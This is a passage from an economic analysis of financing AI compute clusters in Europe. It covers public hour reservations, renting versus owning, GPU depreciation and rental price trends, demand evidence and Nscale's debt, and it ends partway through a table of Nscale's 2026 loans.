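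Public bodies can also set conditions for using their compute. Davies and Vipra suggest requiring users to publish their findings and share the models they train, while still allowing commercial products later. Sieker and colleagues want products built with public resources to follow the same principles of openness and accountability. But a company that has to give away its model may rent compute elsewhere. A hospital may be unable to share a model that could reveal patients' records, and a safety tester may find something too dangerous to publish. Openness also helps the hyperscalers, which can offer a free public model on their own clouds. The simplest solution is to require openness by default and let the allocation board grant exceptions, with published reasons. A public body could instead ask for a share of the profits, though Davies and Vipra found that few programmes do.

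Someone also has to check that public users get what the contract promises. A private operator has an incentive to give them the oldest chips and the least convenient hours, so an auditor should compare their waiting times and hardware with those of paying customers. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that many public institutions check small expenses closely but hardly examine the largest decisions. In their plan, one of the expert boards would audit strategic matters and publish some of its findings.

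### A cluster with 30% of its hours reserved

The illustrative cluster from earlier has 20,000 accelerators, a loan of €900 million and a coverage ratio of 1.24. If its owner had to reserve 30% of all hours for public uses, that would set aside about 52.6 million accelerator-hours a year. This equals 6,000 chips running without a break, 15 times as many chips as Mimer will have.

An independent nine-member board could allocate this time. It would have four scientists, two people from public services, two from small companies and one from a civil-society group. The board might give half the hours to research that passes scientific review, 30% to public services and small languages, and a guaranteed 20% to safety testers. The operator would attend without a vote, but would still run the machine and choose its own customers for the other 70% of the machine's total time.

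The board would also need to decide between reserving chips and reserving time. If the public gets 6,000 particular chips, the arrangement is simple and private customers barely notice it. If it gets the whole machine for 30% of the year, a public project could use all 20,000 chips for about 110 days to train a large model. Private customers would have to stop work during that time, so a company like Microsoft would probably refuse to sign.

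The effect on income depends on what public users pay and on how much of the remaining time the operator can sell. The table assumes a market price of €2.50 an hour and operating costs of €70 million throughout.

| Terms for the reserved hours | Share of other hours sold | Public payment each year | Income lost each year | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 80% | None | None | 1.24 |
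| Free | 80% | None | €105 million | 0.78 |
| Free | 100% | None | €44 million | 1.05 |
| €0.40 an hour, about the operating cost | 80% | €21 million | €84 million | 0.87 |
| €2.00 an hour, used or not | 80% | €105 million | None | 1.24 |

If public users pay nothing, the company is about €50 million short each year and defaults unless its owners add money. Even if it sold all the remaining hours, which no operator can count on, its coverage would be only 1.05, below the 1.15 minimum in Nebius's loan. The board could return unwanted hours to the operator, but if it returned a third of the reservation and the operator sold all that time at half price, the extra €22 million would cover less than half of the shortfall.

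A bank that knew about the reservation in advance would probably lend less. It could lend only about €563 million if the public hours were free and coverage had to stay at 1.24. The owners would have to put in €437 million instead of €100 million, and would receive about €34 million a year instead of €55 million. Over five years they would get back €172 million, so they would lose money unless the ageing chips were still worth at least €265 million.

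Somebody has to pay for the public hours. A government could fill the gap in the loan with a grant of €337 million, or pay €2.00 for each reserved hour, which would come to €526 million over five years. The grant is cheaper, but the government would pay it before knowing whether the machine worked. The EU avoided that risk with the gigafactories by choosing to buy computing time instead. Requiring private builders to give away 30% of their computing time would mostly lead them to build less or build elsewhere.

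### Sale and insolvency

If the company fails, its lenders will want to sell the cluster for as much as possible. A buyer who had to continue a free reservation could expect to earn about €175 million a year after operating costs instead of €280 million, so would pay over a third less. The lenders would try to sell the cluster without the reservation.

An ordinary contract that reserves computing capacity for public users gives them little protection, because it binds the company that signed it but may not bind someone who buys only the chips. A public body can ask the lenders to sign as well and promise that any new operator will keep the reservation, but the lenders will want to lend less or be paid more in return. A government could also make the reservation a condition of the site's permit. That condition should still apply after a change of owner, but not if a buyer moves the chips to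 another country. The public could own 6,000 of the chips, so that the company's creditors could not seize them. It would then need a right to keep them running in the building, with power and cooling, no matter who took over the rest.

The payment terms may matter more than any of these clauses. At €2.00 an hour, the reservation brings in €105 million a year from a customer that is very unlikely to default, so a buyer would want to keep it. If the reservation were free, the buyer would try to end it as soon as the law allowed.

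## The case for renting instead of building

Private borrowers, gigafactory consortia and public bodies would all have to buy chips that lose value every year. A customer who rents can switch to a better chip when one comes out, leaving the owner with the old one. Sceptics of Europe's building plans therefore want governments and most companies to rent, and to spend the savings on putting AI to use.

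Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, published an early version of the cost argument. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, Martens (2024) calculated the cost of equipping each of the EU's nine public supercomputers like Meta's most advanced centre, which reportedly had 600,000 Nvidia chips worth $18 billion. Replacing the chips in all nine every year would cost $162 billion a year. By March 2025, Martens was assuming that a chip would need replacing after about a year and a half, Allwork.Space (2025) reported.

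Nobody in the EU has proposed anything that large, and chips have kept earning money for longer than he expected. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, is four years old. Yet by mid-2026 customers had booked all the rental time on Hopper and Blackwell chips until August or September, and contract prices had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour since October 2025, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

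Fast ageing would not make renting cheap either. If the illustrative cluster lasted only 18 months, its owner would have to earn back €667 million a year on top of €70 million in operating costs. Even with every hour sold, the owner would have to charge €4.21 an hour instead of €2.50. Rental companies include the ageing they expect in their prices, so renters avoid only the unexpected loss of value.

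### Renting or owning the illustrative cluster

Suppose a company wants the illustrative cluster for its own work. Owning it would cost €295 million a year (€225 million in debt service and €70 million in operating costs), however little the company uses the chips. Renting all 20,000 accelerators around the clock at €2.50 an hour each would cost €438 million a year, but a renter can pay for only the hours it needs. Owning is cheaper only if the company uses more than about 67% of the hours.

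| Share of hours used | Yearly cost of renting | Yearly cost of owning | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €131 million | €295 million | Renting, by €164 million |
| 50% | €219 million | €295 million | Renting, by €76 million |
| 67% | About €295 million | €295 million | Neither |
| 80% | €350 million | €295 million | Owning, by €55 million |
| 95% | €416 million | €295 million | Owning, by €121 million |

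These costs leave out any return on the €100 million that the owners put in. If they want 15% a year and the chips are worthless after five years, owning costs another €30 million a year and the threshold rises to 74%. The rental price matters more. At €2.00 an hour the threshold is 84%, and below €1.68 owning costs more than renting even if the company uses every hour. If rents instead rose by 38%, as they did in Raconteur's figures, the company would need to use only 49% of the hours.

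Few European organisations could keep 20,000 accelerators busy two thirds of the time. Bertelsmann Stiftung counted 36 models worldwide that had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train by October 2025. Only two were European, both from Mistral. Mistral has good reason to own machines. It has a site near Paris and announced a $1.2 billion data-centre investment in Sweden in February 2026, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Almost everyone else has smaller or less regular needs, so renting is the better deal for them.

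A large user can also own some accelerators and rent the rest. Suppose it needs 8,000 all year and another 12,000 for three months. Owning all 20,000 would cost €295 million a year, and renting everything by the hour would cost €241 million. Owning the first 8,000 and renting the others would cost about €184 million, if a smaller cluster costs the same per chip and the extra chips are available when the user needs them.

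### What else the money could buy

The opportunity cost of a cluster is the value of the best alternative use of the same money. Bruegel argues that the best alternative is spending on AI adoption, because Europe can gain more from using AI than from developing it. Only 13.5% of European enterprises used AI in 2024, according to *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS. The share was about 41% among large companies but between 11% and 21% among smaller ones. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* points out that the EU has concentrated its spending on large infrastructure and scattered its adoption programmes.

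Governments could encourage adoption without finding much new money. According to Saa-Requejo in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, European public spending amounts to as much as half of GDP, but little of it goes to AI. If health services and schools bought AI tools, they would create a market for firms that turn general models into products for particular sectors. Martens also wants Europe to concentrate on such products, which need far less compute. He argues that European start-ups lack customers, cloud services and investors, none of which a supercomputer provides. Mistral has since found all three, though partly in America.

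The €2 billion that the EU and its member states must find for the first phase of the gigafactories would pay 4,000 people €100,000 a year for five years to help companies and public services use AI. That comparison is a little unfair to the gigafactories, because the public gets computing time for its money, and only the hours that users don't need or hardly value are wasted. Successful adoption would also increase demand for compute, so spending on staff training is partly a bet that there will be enough machines to rent.

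interface warns that very large sites without firm demand could hinder other electrification projects and raise costs across the power system. A half-empty gigafactory would still hold a grid connection that a steelworks might have used.

Some sceptics would rather put the money into Europe's chip industry. In *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, Cytera (2026) argues that Europe should build on companies and laboratories that the rest of the world already needs, such as ASML, the optics maker Zeiss and the Belgian research centre imec. He judges projects by whether they make Europe "harder to bypass". In February 2026 imec opened NanoIC, a shared line on which companies can try out advanced chip technology before mass production. The line cost €2.5 billion, little more than half the price of one gigafactory.

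Kyosovska and Renda would also fund "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate nerve cells and use less energy. Europe is behind on these too. A Chinese machine launched in August 2025 has 2 billion artificial neurons, compared with at most 180 million in the European one. None of this research will soon replace the GPUs in a gigafactory, and Kyosovska and Renda accept that Europe has almost no alternative to foreign chips for now.

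Cytera calls a subsidised cluster without paying users an "expensive and wasteful public customer" of American suppliers. But rented chips are American too, and a European who rents them from a hyperscaler depends on that company as well as the chip maker. The imported hardware is therefore an argument against building only if the money saved goes into something that foreigners need from Europe. In a comparison that favours building, Kyosovska and Renda point out that a marathon winner who runs in foreign shoes is still a national champion.

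### Building smaller, or building to run models

Few of the sceptics think Europe should build nothing. Martens comes close, but he objects specifically to spending public money. Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, calls joining the American and Chinese race "a costly mistake", because chip makers or firms that apply AI may earn the profits instead of the firms that own compute or models. Energy in Europe also costs two to three times as much as in the United States. These are reasons not to spend taxpayers' money on the race, but a private company that disagrees can still risk its shareholders' money.

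CEPS's *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) fully accepts that Europe needs more compute, but prefers smaller, specialised models to imitating the American giants. Bertelsmann Stiftung thinks gigafactories should serve many customers with moderate needs and compete on support and software, because neoclouds are often cheaper. If demand fell short, neoclouds with idle machines would cut their prices further. Several leading neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers who want to rent from a European company often can.

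A third proposal is to build mainly for inference, which does not need one very large site. Kyosovska and Renda suggest adding smaller data centres close to users. CEPS doubts that the gigafactories suit both training and inference, since the cheap, clean power that training needs is often far from customers. Small sites also carry less financial risk, because an operator can wait until the first is full before opening a second.

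For many uses, though, distance hardly matters. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice that delay, but it might matter for a robot. Grimm argues in *Compute für alle* that German robotics firms may need machines nearby because their robots will have to query a model continuously. Grimm makes this argument despite being sceptical of state planning. Garicano and Grimm (2026) contend in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that protectionism and industrial policy will not fix Europe's problems.

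### Cut-offs, shortages and skills

Supporters of building reply that a provider or its government can cut off rented compute. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 kept its best models offline for about two weeks. A company training a model could probably wait that long for rented chips, but a hospital using a model to read scans could not. American cloud firms now sell "sovereign" versions of their services in Europe, but Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) finds that these do not resolve concerns about confidentiality and continuity.

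This is mainly a reason not to rent from American providers. A European neocloud would be safer, but it may also cost more or offer less. *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) warns that the EU could make companies less competitive by pushing them towards weaker European services. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (CERRE, 2025) argues that Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt at a cloud alliance, concentrated on reducing dependence and neglected sustainable business models.

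The risk of a shortage is a stronger argument against renting. Renting by the hour is cheap for irregular users because suppliers keep spare chips ready for them, but in mid-2026 there were none to spare. Users who had relied on renting had to wait, pay more or go without, whatever the supplier's nationality.

Owners also learn by operating their machines. Spreading one training run over tens of thousands of chips takes rare expertise, and a country that only rents may have few people who can do it. But renting clearly doesn't prevent people from gaining that skill, since Mistral learned to build models on other people's computers. Running the building and the hardware takes different skills, and Kyosovska and Renda warn that without training programmes the new sites may have to recruit people with those skills from abroad.

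### Reserved capacity, pooled buying and emergency access

With *reserved capacity*, a customer books chips for a fixed period at a fixed price. This protects the customer from shortages and price rises, but it must pay even when the chips are idle. Reserving the whole illustrative cluster for five years at €2.50 an hour would cost €143 million a year more than owning it, so a long reservation makes sense only at a much lower price. The user with a steady need for 8,000 accelerators might reserve those at €2.00 and rent the rest as needed. It would pay about €206 million a year, €22 million more than if it owned the 8,000, but it would have no debt and no old chips to sell.

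*Pooled buying* lets several users share a reservation. Suppose ten research institutes each need 2,000 accelerators for half the year. If each reserves its own for the full year at €2.50 per accelerator-hour, they pay €438 million in total. If they stagger their work and share 12,000, they pay €263 million. The saving disappears if they all have the same deadline.

Buyers who pool their demand can also bargain for a better price. The Future Society sees the same advantage in linking gigafactories with private European clouds, since users could then make suppliers compete. The gigafactory call is already a joint purchase, as Open Future notes, but the public buyers have tied it to sites that do not yet exist. At €2.50 an hour, the €2 billion for the first phase would rent about 18,000 accelerators continuously for five years from any operator that had them.

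The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would promote common purchasing of cloud and AI services, with openings for smaller European providers. It would also encourage public bodies to use several suppliers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Existing joint purchases are small. According to Meyers, a recent Commission contract for sovereign cloud services was worth €180 million, while agreements between member states and the large American providers are worth at least €10.8 billion.

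An *emergency access right* would let a government take over part of a cluster during a defined crisis, such as an epidemic or a foreign cut-off, at a price agreed beforehand. A tenth of the illustrative cluster for 30 days would cost only €3.6 million at the normal rate. The operator would want more, because it would have to interrupt paying customers and perhaps compensate them. It could limit the disruption by pausing training runs first, since developers regularly save their progress and can resume later. The Commission's proposal addresses a related problem by requiring member states to assess how independent of foreign control cloud services must be if they support disaster response. That assessment would determine which suppliers emergency services may use, but it would not reserve any chips for them.

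ECFR's *Get over your X* argues that Europe needs "just enough" technology of its own to escape its dependence. For compute, that could mean having enough European-run machines to keep essential services going if foreign access were cut off, and renting everything else. Private owners could run those machines and rent them out in normal times. But the machines would have to be in Europe, because European governments couldn't enforce an emergency right to use a data centre in Virginia.

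## Whether the machines can repay their loans before they are outdated

Every plan to build supercomputers in Europe requires someone to buy chips that better ones will soon surpass. A borrower has about five years to earn back the price of the chips, so the case for private debt depends first on how quickly the price of renting them out falls. A public owner has no lender to repay, but it can still pay more for its machine than renting would have cost.

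### Physical, accounting and economic life

Much of the public dispute over how long a GPU lasts confuses three different lifespans. An accelerator's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

Chips rarely break before their loans fall due. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois, where staff replaced six cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That is 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. The H100 rate is rough because it rests on about two cards, but even at several times that rate most chips would outlast a five-year loan. A much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's count of interrupted jobs, which don't always mean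 a dead chip, since a restart fixes most memory errors. Google's last P100 chips still worked when it switched them off in September 2026, nine years after their launch.

Faults do cost money in other ways, including the need for spare capacity. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that each of Delta's GPU nodes was available 99.5% of the time. They estimate that large systems need 5–20% spare capacity, because one fault can stop a job that runs on thousands of linked chips. For the illustrative cluster, that would be roughly 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators that the company has borrowed money to buy but cannot promise to a customer who wants the whole machine.

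The big cloud firms write off their accelerators over five or six years. CoreWeave uses six, in equal yearly amounts and with no residual value, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Critics who think three years would be more honest are mostly arguing about reported profit. If the illustrative cluster's €1,000 million cost is written off over six years, the expense is €167 million a year and the company reports a first-year profit of €42 million after interest. Over three years, the annual expense is €333 million and the first-year result is a loss of €125 million. The company's cash and its coverage ratio of 1.24 are the same either way.

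Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable life for a chip but objects to writing off the same amount each year, because a chip earns most of its money early. When a company buys more chips every year, most of its chips are new and earning well, so equal write-offs make its margins look about ten percentage points better than they would if growth stopped. Lenders are more careful and want their money back in three to five years.

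Economic life is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the market. An A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, costs about $0.40 an hour in power and space and still rents for $1.02 to $1.58. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029. But a chip can earn more than it costs to run and still not earn enough to repay its loan. The illustrative cluster covers its operating costs at €0.50 for each hour sold, but needs €2.11 to pay its lenders as well. At any price in between, it would make sense for the operator to keep the cluster running, but the operator would still default on the loan.

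### What older chips rent and sell for

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices for 17 chips at 75 providers. The table gives the median hourly price for customers who rent on demand.

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2024, such as the B200 | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released from 2020 to 2023, such as the A100 and H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

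The oldest chips lost about 22% a year, despite the shortage in 2026. These medians are crude because the mix of listings changes from month to month. In October 2024 the oldest group cost more than the middle one, which makes little sense for the same kind of service. Some of the rise in the newest group probably comes from the addition of more expensive models to the listings.

The price history of a single chip is easier to interpret. According to Zeoli, the H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 a year later and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts fell as low as $1.70 in October 2025 before the recovery described earlier, and the spot price was $2.75 in mid-September 2026. Over the three years, the price fell by almost 30% a year, with nearly all of the decline before 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the recovery partly to Anthropic,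 whose annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter.

The A100 has the longest price record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and its rent has since fallen about 18% a year. Some of that fall may reflect a change of seller, since hyperscalers charge much more than neoclouds for similar hardware. IntuitionLabs found hyperscalers asking $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour in September 2026, and neoclouds asking $1.99 to $6.79.

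Rents fall mainly because chips improve. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, which had gone on sale about three years earlier, according to Epoch AI. If demand had only kept pace with supply, this improvement alone would have cut the H100's rent by roughly 25% a year.

Second-hand prices have fallen further than rents. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded GPUs, used eBay listings to show that by March 2026 an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold for $1,900, 84% less than when new. A V100 from 2018 sold for $60, down 99%. Prices also fell faster as the chips got older.

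Those prices are a poor guide to the value of a working cluster, though. At $1.02 an hour, an installed A100 that is busy 70% of the time earns about $3,800 a year after running costs, twice what the card sells for on its own. According to Cape Fear Advisors, halls with power, cooling and fast connections are scarce, so operators leave the chips where they are and look for another customer. Under the terms of their loans, CoreWeave, Nscale and the data-centre company IREN also may not sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. A cluster's value after its first contract therefore depends on the rental price in its second.

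### Rents that fall 20% a year

The table applies a fall of 20% a year to the illustrative cluster. That rate is close to the A100's record and milder than the H100's. The company still sells 80% of its hours, and the owners leave all surplus cash in the company.

| Year | Hourly price | Cash after operating costs | Coverage, €900 million borrowed | Surplus kept so far | Coverage, €500 million borrowed | Surplus kept so far |
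|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2.50 | €280 million | 1.24 | €55 million | 2.24 | €155 million |
| 2 | €2.00 | €210 million | 0.93 | €40 million | 1.68 | €240 million |
| 3 | €1.60 | €154 million | 0.68 | −€31 million | 1.23 | €269 million |
| 4 | €1.28 | €109 million | 0.49 | −€147 million | 0.87 | €253 million |
| 5 | €1.02 | €74 million | 0.33 | −€299 million | 0.59 | €202 million |

With €900 million of debt, the company cannot cover its second-year payment from that year's income. The first year's surplus covers the gap, but the company runs out of money in year three. A lender with a covenant like Nebius's, which requires a ratio of 1.15, could step in a year earlier. The chips would still be worth running in year eight, when the hourly price would be €0.52.

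If equity covers half the cost, the company's income also falls short in years four and five, but the surpluses it has kept more than cover the debt. The owners are left with €202 million of the €500 million they put in, plus whatever the old chips are worth. More equity keeps the lenders safe, but under both arrangements the cluster earns €828 million in five years, less than it cost.

The problem could go unnoticed in the accounts for a while. If the cluster were depreciated over six years, its book value after three years would still be €500 million, although at these prices it would earn only about €228 million in the remaining three.

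If the owners keep every surplus in the company, the cluster with €900 million of debt can withstand a price fall of about 8.5% a year, and the one with €500 million can withstand about 30%. Unsold hours are just as dangerous. If the price stayed at €2.50 but the operator sold only 60% of the hours, the more indebted company's coverage would be 0.86 in its first year.

The starting rent matters as much as how fast it falls. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, cleared $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. A buyer who had borrowed 90% of the price on the illustrative terms would have owed about $9,000 a year. Coverage would have been 3.6, then 2.0, then 1.6, so the loan would have been safe even though the rent collapsed. For a buyer with the same debt who had to sign a one-year contract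 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, coverage would have been 0.88.

The H100's record is therefore less reassuring for today's borrowers than it looks. Buyers in 2023 did well because rents were very high relative to the price of the chips when they started. A lender who sizes a loan on late-2026 rents is relying on a shortage that may end before the loan is repaid.

A public customer helps more in this scenario than it did when prices were steady. The EU and member states would pay the company €68 million a year, at a fixed price, for time on the illustrative cluster. If the hours they bought replaced private sales, the company would run out of money in year four instead of year three. If they bought time that would otherwise be idle, the company would repay the whole loan and have about €41 million left.

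### Who carries the risk under a fixed contract

A five-year take-or-pay contract at €2.50 an hour would keep coverage at 1.24 throughout, however far the market price fell. The customer would bear the loss, paying €1,752 million over five years for 80% of the hours, while a competitor renting the same hours year by year would pay €1,178 million. In the last year, the customer would pay almost two and a half times the market price.

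A customer in that position has a strong reason to renegotiate or leave. Meta could absorb the extra €574 million, but it would bankrupt many AI start-ups, leaving the lender exposed to the market price when that price is low.

Shorter contracts split the risk. With a fixed price for three years and the market price afterwards, the company would save €165 million by the end of year three, make its fourth payment and fail in year five. If its owners withdrew the surpluses as they arose, it would fail in year four. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan has this weakness.

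Exit clauses can also reduce the revenue that a long contract guarantees. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus clusters, a total of up to $45 billion. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, so a cautious lender would count on only $3.75 billion.

### Evidence on demand

The best recent evidence on demand is the filing that Anthropic published in November 2026 before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm. Second-quarter revenue a year earlier was $787 million (Fortune, 2026). But growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Sacra puts its operating margin excluding share-based pay and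 non-cash charitable gifts at 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

Anthropic also has three computing agreements, including one with SpaceX, that would total about $145 billion if they run their full term, according to inter.capital. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, the agreements would cover about three and a half years of spending, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

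Chips will probably stay scarce if that growth continues. But if Anthropic's revenue falls short of its plans, a lot of capacity could return to the rental market at once, and European operators would have to cut their prices to match, even if Anthropic had never been their customer.

Some of the demand may also depend on circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the customers who buy its products. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Nvidia's purchase of computing time from Mistral is a small European example.

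The evidence from European businesses is much weaker. Only 13.5% of them used AI in 2024, according to the CEPS study cited earlier, and that figure doesn't measure how many chip-hours they need. A firm that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions counts as much as one that trains its own models. To buy all the hours the illustrative cluster is assumed to sell, 1,000 firms would each have to spend about €350,000 a year. The five companies that bought computing time from Mistral in advance are better evidence.

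Cui and colleagues report average utilisation of 51% for Delta's A100s and 20% for its H100s, which were still new to the system. Utilisation measures how hard a chip is working, but the share of hours sold matters more to a lender, because a commercial operator earns the same from a rented chip even if it sits half idle. The signs in 2026 were good, since on-demand capacity had sold out by the spring and Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply in November.

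Strong demand for chips does not guarantee demand for any particular developer's models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% within a year, mostly because rivals released better models. The median leading model still on sale a year later earned nearly as much as before, but only because the market had grown about twelvefold.

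OpenRouter's customers are those who can most easily switch models. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model thoroughly to switch more slowly, which would help Domyn keep its bank customers. Still, a neocloud can rent its chips to whichever developer is doing best, while Mistral and Domyn plan to repay their loans partly with revenue from their own models. They therefore need the chips to hold their value and must also keep releasing models that customers prefer.

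### Supply is growing quickly too

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips also have better memory and connections, which matter a lot for inference, or running a model. An older chip can therefore fall behind at inference faster than its raw computing power suggests.

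So far revenue has kept up with agent capacity. According to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), the leading developers' revenues have recently been growing about fivefold a year. That is slightly faster than agent capacity, which fits with the rise in rents during 2026. Anthropic's growth of 47% in the third quarter would multiply its revenue by about 4.6 over a full year, so one more slowdown would leave its revenue growing more slowly than the world's capacity.

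Epoch AI, which published both of those estimates, has also described two quite different futures. *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares the supply of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, with demand for them. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model is growing 3.4 times. If those trends continue, a shortage is likely and the price of using large models will rise. The article's estimates are uncertain, however. They put the number of tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce at the end of 2025 between 500 million and 20 billion a second, and demand between 200 million and 4 billion, so either could be larger.

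Li and Bye estimate that if only a fifth of the computing power from the chips that factories will make by the end of 2027 served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the recent trend continues, the leading developers will earn about $1 trillion. Li and Bye accept that there may be a glut.

If revenue were $1 trillion, revenue per chip from paying customers would have to be roughly 60–80% lower than today's prices imply. Rents need not fall as much, since developers could accept lower margins or use more of the chips for research. But if the illustrative cluster's rent dropped by 60% after the first year and stayed there, even the company that financed half its cost with equity would run out of money in year four.

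### Why better models could lower or raise demand

A more efficient model needs fewer chip-hours for each answer. Customers then pay less per answer and may ask for more of them, and the effect on demand for chips depends on how many more. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price.

Suppose a new model halves both the price of an answer and the computing needed to produce it. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers would ask for 41% more answers, and demand for chip-hours would fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would ask for 183% more, and demand for chip-hours would rise by 41%. The second outcome is the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource.

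Two papers on cryptocurrencies whose mining doubles as useful computing differ on whether lower prices would raise or reduce total spending on computing. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) expects demand for inference to have an elasticity above one, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites recent studies of cloud computing that mostly found elasticities below one. One study found an average between 0.63 and 0.94, depending on the group of machines, and another found about 0.5. At those values, a 20% price cut would reduce total spending by between 1% and 11%.

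The cloud studies are the only measurements here, but they cover ordinary rented computers, whose uses are well established. They also hold everything except price constant, whereas AI models have been getting cheaper and better at the same time. A model that can do a day's programming creates demand that a price cut on last year's model would not have. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of inference of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, yet total spending has risen sharply. That looks like a Jevons effect, but better models could account for much of the increase.

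Efficiency also affects which chips people want. If smaller models can do today's work, everyday users can switch to them, and older chips stay useful for longer. *DumpsterCluster* shows that careful programming can get a 70-billion-parameter model to run on $60 GPUs. This helps people who buy those GPUs second-hand, but a company that borrowed to buy them new would need to charge far higher rents.

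### What each position needs

For a public body that pays cash, the illustrative cluster costs €1,350 million over five years, including operating costs but no interest. If the public uses 80% of the hours, each hour used costs €1.93. Renting the same hours from year to year would be cheaper if rents started at €2.50 an hour and fell by more than about 13% a year. The table shows this threshold alongside those for private debt.

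| Position | What has to be true | Published data that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Private builders who borrow 90% | Rents fall by less than about 8.5% a year, or customers who can pay sign fixed contracts as long as the loan | Rental indexes for the newest chips, and the prices at which customers renew |
| Private builders with a public customer | Public users mostly take hours that nobody else would have bought | Hours sold to private customers at each gigafactory, before and after the public purchases start |
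| Public owners | Rents fall by less than about 13% a year, or users need work done that no supplier would rent them chips for | Hours used, waiting times and the market price of similar chips |
| Renters | Rents fall faster than that, and suppliers have chips to spare when users need them | On-demand prices and how often providers sell out |

These thresholds are for one hypothetical cluster, and a builder with cheaper power or a higher starting rent could survive a steeper decline. They still show that the positions depend on different market conditions. At a decline of 10% a year, the heavily indebted company would narrowly fail, while a public owner would still do better than a renter.

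Some of the data needed to answer this question already exist. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly rental indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 that combine posted prices with surveys of contracts. The B200 index is the most relevant because it covers the generation that borrowers have been buying recently. Renewal prices would be more useful, however, because spot prices can mislead when most chips are on long contracts. Company accounts such as Nscale's can show whether income is arriving as planned, but they seldom reveal renewal prices. Many of the contracts behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan will probably not come up for renewal until around 2029.

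## Who bears the losses when a debt-financed project fails

When a cluster earns too little to repay its loan, people who never chose to invest in it can lose money, including its suppliers, its customers and taxpayers. Nscale, a neocloud based in London, is a useful example because it had to publish its debts and contracts when it applied to sell shares in New York. Its debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion nine months later, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt and a bigger bet* (Dina, 2026). The company is still building and raising money.

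### Nscale's debts

Nscale took on nearly all of the new debt in one quarter, since it owed only $137.4 million at the end of June. Lenders had promised some of the money well before then. In February, funds managed by Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led a $1.4 billion delayed-draw loan for chips in Europe, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. Particle.news' *Nscale Secures $790 Million for Norway AI Data Center Expansion* reports that the company also obtained $790 million for a campus at Narvik in northern Norway. In August, Nscale (2026) announced two more loans, for sites in Texas and North Carolina. In September, it agreed to more than $3 billion of convertible financing, including a $2 billion commitment from Nvidia.

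| Financing in 2026 | Amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for several European clusters | $1.4 billion | Funds run by Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx, with other asset managers and banks |
| Narvik campus, Norway | $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and the state agency Export Finance Norway |
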